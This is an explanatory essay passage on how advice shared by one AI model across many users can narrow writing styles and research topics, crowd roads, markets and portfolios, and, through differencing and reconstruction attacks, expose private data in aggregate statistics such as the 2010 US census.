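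Here λ measures how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose Ann likes to use a dash in 10% of her sentences and Bob in 50%, the assistant starts at 60%, and λ is 0.5 for both writers. The assistant may stay as it is, learn from both writers' text, or learn separately for each of them. The model then gives these results:

| | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
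| Without an assistant | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| Shared assistant that never changes | 35% | 55% | 20 |
| Shared assistant that learns from both | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Personal assistants that learn two-thirds from their own user and one-third from everyone | 15% | 45% | 30 |
| Personal assistants that learn only from their own user | 10% | 50% | 40 |

Retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing changes the style those users move towards, but Ann and Bob end up as far apart as they would without retraining. Personalisation keeps them further apart. In simulations with 100 writers, full personalisation tripled the measure of variety compared with no personalisation, from 0.057 to 0.171.

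Thejaswi and colleagues also show why writers might conform more than is good for them as a group. A writer who adopts the standard style gains clarity and polish, but makes everyone else's writing a little less distinctive. If nobody values distinctive writing, this externality disappears and a common style is simply useful.

The model covers style but not ideas, and its numbers do not come from real writers. A real assistant might learn that Ann dislikes dashes and still suggest the same plot to her and Bob. In the Spotify experiment, personalised podcast recommendations made listeners less alike, which supports the general idea. But a recommender chooses from many people's podcasts, whereas a chatbot's suggestions all come from one model.

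### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) is the largest study of AI and variety. It analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify from titles and abstracts the 310,957 papers (0.75%) whose research used AI.

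Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI also became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But as a group, the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. The study placed every paper in a space where papers on similar topics are close together, then measured the width of the region that a batch of papers covered. The typical width was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

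The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, and does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Adding AI papers to the existing ones can't reduce the range of topics they cover together. Science would become narrower only if scientists wrote AI papers instead of papers on other topics, which may be happening but is harder to measure.

The study is observational, and productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI. Hao and colleagues found similar advantages when they compared scientists whose early careers were alike, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. They also count only AI use that a title or abstract reveals, so a biologist who drafted an ordinary paper with ChatGPT would not count as an AI user.

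Most of the AI in the study was not a chatbot. It included decades of older techniques, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. Results for the period since ChatGPT's release are similar but preliminary. The scientists did not all consult one system, so shared answers are probably not the main reason their topics converged. Hao and colleagues suggest instead that AI works best where data is plentiful, which draws scientists to the same subjects. A similar incentive could narrow research even if every scientist used a different model.

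### A shared preference for existing policies

Similar answers matter more when they favour one side of a decision. University of Waterloo researchers tested whether chatbots prefer whatever is already in place, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In one case, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that a chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but the same chatbot advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about ending it.

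The researchers wrote two versions of 24 such dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They put the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. The chatbots supported a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so switching to another company's model would not have helped much.

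Suppose officials in 100 cities ask a chatbot about the same policy and all follow its advice. If ten cities already have the policy, seven keep it and about 31 others adopt it, for a total of 38. An adviser that ignored whether a city already had the policy and supported it 52% of the time, the average of the two rates, would leave 52 cities with it. If 50 cities had the policy at the start, both advisers would leave 52 with it, but the biased one would cause fewer cities to change. A bias toward existing policy can therefore slow the spread of a new policy or help preserve an old one.

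Some caution about change is reasonable, since repealing a policy has its own drawbacks. The bias was also less clear outside policy. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but that person may already have a charger at home, and the researchers call the result tentative. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of bias. The university's account, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), says such advice could slow progress on climate change, but that depends on people following it, which the study did not test.

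People have status quo bias too, but there is evidence that it is stronger in models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the two in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice, a pattern the human participants did not show.

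### From a shared lean to changed opinions

Models can also share political leanings. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others, which found that language models over-represent particular opinions. This would shift a population's opinions only if users adopted some of what they read.

People who consult the same chatbot sometimes become more alike. Wright and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing with an opinionated model affected people's views, and another in which messages from a language model persuaded people on policy issues. Both experiments used text that took a side. Ordinary answers usually favor a side less strongly, and the user may have asked about a different topic.

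Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, studied more ordinary use by having American adults check climate claims with ChatGPT. How credible they found the answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, including age and existing acceptance of climate science. After Wang accounted for such differences, appeals to authority in ChatGPT's answers were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes. This correlation does not show that the answers changed anyone's mind.

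A small effect would be hard to detect even in a good experiment. Suppose a shared lean moves one user in 100 from one side of an evenly divided question to the other. If ten million people ask, 100,000 of them change sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, an experiment would need about 39,000 people using the leaning model and another 39,000 using a neutral one. Together, that is roughly sixteen times as many participants as in the study that switched X's algorithm on and off.

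## What happens when everyone's advice concerns the same scarce thing?

A tip that a road is empty becomes false if enough drivers follow it. Similarly, a product name stops being distinctive when an assistant suggests it to many developers. Both are examples of a *congestion game*, a situation in which the value of a choice depends on how many others make it. Advice shared with many people can fail even if it was accurate when given, because following it changes the conditions it describes.

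### Two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied a simple game of this kind in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Every morning, *N* commuters choose between two identical roads. If *n* of them choose the same road, driving it takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so with 50 commuters each extra car adds 1.6 minutes for everyone on that road.

| | 25 on each road | 47 on one road, 3 on the other |
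|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the busier road | 60 | 95.2 |
| Minutes on the quieter road | 60 | 24.8 |
| Average per commuter | 60 | 91.0 |
| Minutes for one commuter who leaves the busier road alone | 61.6 | 26.4 |

With 25 drivers on each road, nobody can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. With the 47:3 split, any one of the 47 could save 69 minutes by switching. The switch would also save 1.6 minutes for each of the 46 drivers still on the crowded road, and add 1.6 minutes for each of the three on the other road.

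### One added sentence

Ezaki and colleagues had 50 AI agents play the game for 60 days. Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 mini, and none could communicate with the others. The agents started on random roads. From then on, each saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days, plus a traffic broadcast that was the same for everyone. The researchers tested four broadcasts, running each ten times.

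| Broadcast | Typical mean travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip with a warning | 95 minutes |

If the agents had tossed coins, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

Without a broadcast, the agents' own experience of the traffic was enough to align their choices. In one run, 29 agents took the slower road on the second day and 21 took the faster one. The next morning, all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. About 99% of the agents kept switching roads each day.

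The tip about the quieter road almost solved the congestion, but adding a warning brought it back. The agents were warned that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. An agent on the crowded road that believed this had a reason to stay, because its own road would get faster if the others left. But every agent was running the same model, and nearly all of them stayed, so the warning prevented the predicted rush. The quiet road was still quiet the next morning, so the agents received the same tip and warning again.

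About 96% of the agents ended up on one road, and only 7% changed roads on a typical day. The few that tried the quiet road usually went back the next day, even though their journey had been short. When the researchers extended the ten runs to day 100, all ten stayed stuck.

In one of these runs, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 89% of the reasons they gave. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice. Still, "others will switch, so I'll stay" is sensible reasoning for a single driver, and a reviewer who read one of these answers would probably approve it.

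### Other models and settings

The warning also made Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but it added only about three minutes to Haiku's average journey and five to Gemini's. Neither model got permanently stuck on one road. Both already avoided the recommended road about three-quarters of the time when given only the tip.

Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced the damage. In the five runs that allowed the comparison, its average under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes without reasoning to 70.0 with low reasoning effort and 74.7 with medium. But more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck with or without the warning, and averaged 92.4 minutes with the tip alone. It seems to have anticipated the rush unprompted.

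The warning's wording also mattered, since one rephrased version had the full effect while another gave an average of 83 minutes. All the prompts asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the warning to part of a group of 20 agents, while the rest received the previous day's travel times. The average journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

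Warning a few agents helps because the two messages have opposite effects. About 70% of agents that see the travel times choose the road that was quieter, which is too many, while only about 4% of warned agents do. If a share *w* of the agents receives the warning and each group keeps choosing at the same rate, the roads balance when 0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.04*w* = 0.5, which gives a *w* of about 30%. Real mixtures were less balanced than this predicts, partly because mixing the groups changed how they behaved.

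The best mixture did no better than the plain tip did with 50 agents. An operator would also need to know in advance how each group responds and accept giving different users different information about the same road.

### People in the same traffic

The researchers then recruited 240 people online to play the game in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for shorter journeys. Half the groups saw yesterday's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The others saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages are about what coin tosses would give in a group that size.

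Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, and these habits lasted through the session. Under the warning, the human groups followed the tip 51% of the time on average, while 98 of 100 GPT agents followed it less than 10% of the time. Ezaki and colleagues think the variety among people may have kept the human groups balanced, but they did not test this separately. As far as the experiment shows, people were no better than the GPT agents at predicting the traffic.

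Another 240 people played in 24 groups that also contained AI agents, all with the tip and the warning. People knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| Agents among the 20 players | People's average | Agents' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

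The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. With 15 agents in the group, people chose it 91% of the time. They did not need to understand why it was empty, since their average guess for the share of AI players stayed between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the journeys last 80 and 40 minutes, so people came close to the best result available to them. They also helped the agents, which averaged about 96 minutes in groups without people. But the group average of 71 minutes doesn't show that the agents' journeys took almost twice as long as the people's. If the agents had been acting for clients, those clients would have had the longer journeys.

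The differences between the mixed groups are less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers tended to fill the groups that had more people before the others and completed some groups after seeing early results.

### When the better model loses its edge

People did well in the mixed groups because they differed from the majority. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) asked in *Crowded at the Frontier* how long a better model can keep this kind of advantage as more players adopt it. In their game, players choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win.

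Suppose 100 people play through AI agents. An ordinary model picks side A 60% of the time, and a better model notices this and picks side B 80% of the time. If ten players use the better model, about 56 players are on A and 44 on B, so the better model usually wins. With 25 users, the sides are even. With 40, about 56 players are on B, and the better model usually loses. In general, the advantage disappears when the better model's share of players reaches

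*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

Here ε is how far the ordinary model's choices are from 50% (0.1 in the example), and *q* is how often the better model picks the opposite side (0.8). Making the better model more reliable raises *q*, so the advantage disappears sooner.

Chong and colleagues ran a small pilot with 11 agents, using two versions of Google's Gemini. When only one agent used the stronger model, it had a slight and uncertain advantage. When two or three used it, they had no advantage, and when six did, they performed worse than the others. Giving each agent a private random number to help it break away from the group did not restore the advantage, because few choices followed the number.

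Other work suggests that better models don't remove the problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that AI agents shared limited capacity no better than people or simple rules did. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), more sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group depending on the capacity available per agent.

### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

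The two roads never changed in response to the drivers, apart from filling up. In a market, a popular seller can also raise its prices or turn customers away. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market with these responses. Fifty AI agents each had a load to send every day for 30 days and chose from 20 carriers. The simulation worked as follows:

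1. Each agent saw a list of carriers with their prices, ratings and sizes, and ranked its top three.
2. The load went to the first of the three with enough capacity left that day. If all three were full, nobody carried it and the shipper bore the cost of the delay.
3. Carriers that received more requests than they could handle raised their prices. One with room for 50 tons and requests for 150 would charge 20% more the next day.
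4. Shippers reviewed the carriers they used, and the reviews updated the ratings.

On the first day, one carrier received up to 76% of the requests. In the market that the researchers used to compare models, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same carrier. It was cheap and had a good record, so each agent had a sound reason to choose it, but it could not serve them all.

The market then partly reversed this concentration. In the first five runs with GPT agents, the three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% for random choices. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum. Some of the displaced business went to carriers with few or no reviews, which gave them a chance to earn a rating.

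Capacity limits caused most of the movement of customers away from the favourite. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, it lost customers more slowly but ended up with a similar share. The shift raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the benefit shippers got from the market.

### Showing what is left

Showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day was the remedy that clearly worked. It lowered the top three carriers' final share from an average of 46% over ten ordinary runs to 29%. It also doubled the shippers' benefit, mostly because more loads got delivered. The combined benefit to shippers and carriers rose too, so the shippers' gain did not come entirely at the carriers' expense.

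The display worked better than the traffic warning probably because it showed choices that other shippers had already made. An agent that arrived late in the day could see that the favourite was nearly full and go elsewhere. The commuters all chose at the same moment, so they couldn't learn from a broadcast what the others would choose.

Splitting the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect. The top three carriers' share averaged 41%, below the usual 46%, but five runs are too few to distinguish a modest benefit from chance. Mixing the models could add little variety because they had the same favourite at the start. Listing the carriers in a fixed order or displaying their popularity made no clear difference either.

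Shorter lists made GPT agents' choices less concentrated. When these agents saw ten or fewer randomly chosen carriers, the top three carriers got 26% to 31% of first choices, because the favourite was missing from many lists. With Claude agents, the top three got about the same share however long the list was, so in this market an all-Claude population spread its choices more evenly than a mixture of models did.

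Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day pile-up as a worst case. All 50 agents used the same prompt template and differed mainly in their stated priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Real companies would write their own instructions and have their own contracts. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so the simulation can't show how much a market would benefit from better ratings if reliability did affect delivery.

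### Navigation apps on real streets

Navigation apps have been giving millions of drivers related advice for years. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* explains that they typically minimise each driver's own travel time and do not consider whether a residential street can absorb the extra cars. Each shortcut can help the driver who takes it while the added traffic harms the people who live along it.

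Residents and local governments have complained about this for a decade. *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods* (Brasuell, 2016) describes a man in Takoma Park, Maryland, who became a "Waze impostor" to fight the traffic the app was sending down the street. The City of Bellevue's *routes of health final report* describes navigation systems directing hurried drivers onto streets near schools and parks. These accounts show where the harm falls, but not how much of it the apps cause. The traffic in Takoma Park followed repairs to a nearby street, so some drivers would have looked for a detour even without an app.

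Simulations can compare the same city with and without the apps' advice. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modelled the San Francisco Bay Area with every driver receiving updated routes. About 7,000 kilometres of local roads got more traffic in the morning rush hour. On three-quarters of that length, traffic rose by fewer than six vehicles, which residents might not notice. But 110 kilometres became newly congested, so the harm was concentrated on a small part of the network.

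AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* cites a 2018 study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which new jams could form if just 20% of drivers followed an app's suggestions to avoid congestion.

Google's researchers emphasise the benefits. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users save 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that those it sends on a different route save 12.5%. Both this and the Bay Area result could be true, since drivers can save time while a few streets get much worse. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), which used routes from Google Maps, TomTom and two other services, found that the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light. It also cites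 earlier research in which routing advice lengthened journeys or moved traffic from highways to local streets.

All these estimates depend on how the simulated drivers behave. To measure the effect on a real street, researchers would need to know which cars were there because an app had sent them. The companies have released little of that information, as City Monitor points out, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

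### Investment advice that people follow

The field evidence on money is better because brokerage records show what people did after getting advice. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used data linking investors' conversations to their trades on a US wealth-management platform, which introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. After people started using the assistant, the share of their new purchases that went to index funds, which hold a broad range of stocks, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks.

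In *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026), Gupta, who supervised the research, describes an episode that makes the cause clearer. In December 2025, the platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage specific recommendations, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers that recommended a particular purchase rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by eight percentage points and then fell by eight. One edit by an operator therefore changed what a population of investors bought, although each recommendation would have looked like ordinary advice.

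The advice was also highly concentrated, with one Vanguard fund, VTI, receiving 54% of the recommendations. Yet most of these investors probably benefited. Baldinger estimates that better diversification saved them 0.43% a year in expected returns, or $43 on a $10,000 portfolio. An index fund spreads money across many companies, so a crowd of buyers puts less pressure on any one share price than if they all bought the same stock.

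Chatbots give different advice when people ask them to choose stocks. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily recommendations from several models and found undiversified portfolios of large companies that get a lot of media attention. A version of ChatGPT put 18% to 20% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), and other companies' models showed a similar pattern. The study measured what the models recommended, not what anyone bought.

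There is some evidence that chatbots influence trading in individual stocks too. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), researchers found that small investors' trades began to match ChatGPT's view of company news soon after the chatbot was released. The match almost disappeared when ChatGPT was offline, though it should have continued if investors and the chatbot had simply been reacting to the same news.

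### From shared advice to wrong prices

If enough investors buy the same shares on the same advice, they could push prices away from what the companies are worth. In *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, Alsahli (2026) predicts that people who rely on similar models will make the same mistakes, and that professional investors could profit by trading against them.

That prediction rests mainly on theory and simulation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, they found that the remaining tendencies were more alike among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

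In a simulated market, replacing random traders with AI agents brought the price closer to the share's true value. The agents' agreement helped because they could see an accurate estimate of that value. The researchers then gave all the agents commentary claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, since every piece of commentary told the agents to trade on the lower figure. Real investors see conflicting news, and some would ignore it.

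Klement (2026) explains in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that a simulation was used because AI-driven investing does not yet make up a major share of the market. Baldinger's study shows that shared advice changes what people buy, but not that their purchases have distorted prices.

### Appointments and purchases

Assistants that book appointments or shop for people could create the same kind of congestion. If a thousand assistants request the earliest appointment at the best-rated clinic, most of their users will settle for something else, and a few may get nothing while other clinics have free slots. Similarly, some loads in the freight market went undelivered because all three of a shipper's choices were full.

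Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest that agents acting for well-resourced users could monopolise appointment slots, and propose caps or priority queues as remedies. They present this as a research topic and do not report observing it. Neither their argument nor the freight simulation shows that real booking or shopping agents crowd people out. A booking platform could test this by showing the remaining places on some days and hiding them on others, then comparing how many customers got a place.

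## What can many harmless questions reveal that no single one does?

Crowding happens only when people act on the advice they get, but answers can also disclose a secret when someone compares them. The average salaries of the team of eight before and after the colleague left revealed that colleague's salary. Questions asked on the same day can disclose a secret just as well.

Suppose a company's staff database reports salary totals but rejects any question that covers fewer than ten people. A manager asks for the total salary of all 41 engineers and gets 2,310,000, then asks for the total for engineers who joined before September and gets 2,249,000. Only one engineer joined later, so subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's salary, 61,000. This method is called *differencing*. Each question covers at least 40 people, and a manager planning a budget could have a good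 reason to ask either.

The database could also refuse a question if its group differs from an earlier group by fewer than ten people. But suppose 20 of the engineers work only on software, 20 work only on hardware, and the newcomer works on both. The manager can ask for three totals:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who works on software | 21 | 1,161,000 |
| Everyone who works on hardware | 21 | 1,210,000 |
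| Everyone who works on only one of them | 40 | 2,249,000 |

Any two of these groups differ by at least 21 people, so the new rule allows all three questions. The software and hardware totals add up to 2,371,000, which includes the newcomer's salary twice. Subtracting the total for people who work on only one of the two leaves 122,000, which is twice that salary.

### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

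A small random error in every answer would make this subtraction unreliable. But *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that small errors do not protect people if the database answers enough questions. In the version explained in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020), each person has a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have taken medical leave. An attacker who knows everything else about them asks how many people in various groups have taken leave, describing each group by its members' characteristics without naming anyone.

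Suppose the database covers 100 people and every answer is within 5 of the truth. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker asks about every possible group.
2. They look for a list of 100 yeses and noes that fits every answer to within 5. At least one exists, because the true list fits.
3. Whichever list they find is right about at least 80 people.

To see why, suppose a list is wrong about more than 20 people. At least 11 of those mistakes go in the same direction; for example, 11 people who took leave might have a "no" on the list. The attacker asked how many of those 11 people took leave. The true answer is 11, so the database must have answered at least 6. The list implies an answer of 0, which is more than 5 away from the database's answer, so the attacker has already ruled the list out.

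Asking about every possible group would take about 10³⁰ questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack that needs a number of questions proportional to the number of people, *n*. The attacker asks about random groups and uses a standard optimisation method to find a list that fits the answers. This works if the errors are well below √*n*.

The square root appears because mistakes in a list partly cancel out. Suppose a list is wrong about 10,000 people, too high for half of them and too low for the other half. A random group contains about half of the 10,000, and by chance its total will typically be off by about 50, half the square root of 10,000. The attacker will notice this mismatch and reject the list if the database's errors are at most 5, but the list could easily pass if they are around 500.

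For a database of a million people, √*n* is 1,000, or 0.1% of the population, while for 100 people it is 10, or 10%. A large database can therefore give answers that are quite accurate in percentage terms and still resist this attack.

A database can resist reconstruction without being private. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes a database that answers every question from a random half of its records. Nobody could reconstruct three-quarters of the secrets, because half of them are missing, but the answers could reveal everything about the people in the chosen half. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper also carried out reconstruction attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent such attacks while adding less noise to its answers than the theory suggests is necessary.

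### Differential privacy

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, describe the goal as letting an analyst learn about a population while protecting the individuals whose data it comes from. Their preferred approach is *differential privacy*, which Microsoft's *Database Privacy* explains as making a system behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one individual is in the data. More exactly, a randomised way of answering has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible answers:

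P(answer in *S*, given *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in *S*, given *D*′)

To limit what a count of people reveals about any one of them, a database can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, the answer is typically off by about 10, and changing one person's record makes any answer at most 1.11 times as likely.

The privacy losses from separate answers add up. Suppose an attacker knows everyone's record except one colleague's, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this colleague has taken medical leave. The table shows how confident the attacker could become by asking questions with an ε of 0.1 each.

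| Questions | Total ε | e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and an attacker will usually learn less. But the guarantee after 100 questions is almost worthless. To keep the total ε at 1, the database would have to use an ε of 0.01 for each of the 100 answers, which would increase the average error from 10 to 100. An error of 100 hardly matters in a count of a million people, but it would make any count of the 41 engineers useless.

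The limit also has to cover everyone who might share what they learn. If ten employees each get a total ε of 1 and pool their answers, together they have used 10. One person with ten accounts could do the same. So a company's assistant can't protect a staff database by tracking each conversation separately.

### Reconstructing the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tested a reconstruction attack on its own tables. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single census blocks, the smallest areas it reports on. To protect people's privacy, it had swapped some households' locations before making the tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Bureau used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to work out each resident's block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

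One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. No single table includes all of these facts. For larger blocks, the researchers used software to search for a set of residents that fit all the tables.

They also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. An attacker could establish this from the published tables alone, and would know which reconstructed records exactly matched those in the Bureau's confidential, swapped file. With only 32 sets of tables, the blocks with one possible solution were home to 83 million people. Adding two more sets about race raised that number by 14 million.

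### How much did the census tables disclose?

Reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker would have to match them by address, sex and age to a list of named people, such as those that marketing companies sell. The attacker could then add each person's race and ethnicity to the list. According to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), the Census Bureau's earlier analysis found that an attacker with the most accurate possible list could correctly identify about 180 million people, or 58% of the population. John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist at the time, called the results "alarming".

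Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Later work found that many blocks have only one solution, which answers the objection for the 97 million people in those blocks. Abowd and colleagues calculated that, nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the Bureau's file on the characteristics they compared.

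Ruggles, a historical demographer, argued that the experiment is pointless unless reconstruction finds people more reliably than chance does. The national totals support this criticism. With an accurate list of names, the attack in the 2023 paper was right for 77.9% of the people it matched, while guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block was right 76.6% of the time. With commercial lists from around 2010, guessing did better, at 45.9% compared with 41.2% for the attack.

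But the national totals don't show a difference between groups. Suppose nine of a block's ten residents are white and one is Asian. Guessing "white" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about the Asian resident. It also discloses nothing about the nine white residents as individuals, since the guess about each would be the same if that person had never answered the census.

Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block. They narrowed this group to the 3.4 million who lived in blocks with only one solution and were the only resident of their sex and age group. With an accurate list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and was correct for about 95% of those matches. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was correct about 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was correct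 about 20% of the time. The 2.5% was bound to be low because the researchers had selected people for whom that guess fails, but the selection didn't guarantee the 95%. With the commercial lists, the attack correctly identified about 560,000 people in this group.

The 58% figure thus reflects how alike neighbours are more than what the tables disclosed. The tables did disclose information about a much smaller group of people, who stood out from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues suggest that people would be more worried if an attacker could learn that they were in a same-sex marriage or that their child was adopted, but their experiment did not try to reconstruct those facts.

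The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for the vulnerable group fell to 22%, close to proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households would have reduced it only to about 78%. The new system also makes data about very small places less accurate. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of the records reconstructed from the new tables matched the original responses, compared with 74% for the old tables.

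### When the questions are the data

People also reveal things through what they ask. If people who search for a drug later look up a particular symptom unusually often, the drug may be causing it, even if none of them has reported a side effect. One person's searches can't show this, because the symptom may have nothing to do with the drug.

In 2013, Ryen White and co-authors used search logs to study paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Research published in 2011 had found signs that taking the two together raises blood sugar. White's team examined six million people's searches from 2010, before that finding was public. About 10% of the people who searched for both drugs also searched for terms related to high blood sugar, compared with about 5% of those who searched only for paroxetine and 4% of those who searched only for pravastatin.

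Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2013), in *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs*, also used search logs, and found a high correlation between the side effects suggested by searches and those already known. Patients and doctors are more likely to report sudden reactions that start soon after someone takes a drug, so searches may be most useful for finding milder ones that develop later. *Analyzing Information Seeking and Drug-Safety Alert Response by Health Care Professionals* explains that such methods account for the time between a search for a drug and a search for a symptom. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a study of 80 million consenting users over 18 months, which also found that search logs can contribute to drug safety.

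### Why Google Flu Trends failed

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the volume of certain searches to estimate how many people had flu. In 2014, David Lazer and co-authors reported in *Science* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the proportion of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

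One problem was how Google's researchers chose the searches. They tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points on past flu levels and kept the 45 that worked best together. With so many candidates, some will fit by chance or because they are popular in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine. Lazer's team suggested that Google had increased some flu-related searches by recommending them to users, which would have made flu seem more common. News coverage of flu can also prompt healthy people to look it up.

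The drug study was less exposed to these problems because it compared people who used the same search engines in the same year. Suppose a new search feature had doubled everyone's searches about high blood sugar. The three figures would have been 20%, 10% and 8%, and people who searched for both drugs would still have been about twice as likely as the other two groups to search for high blood sugar. If a new feature had doubled searches about flu, Flu Trends would have reported about twice as much flu.

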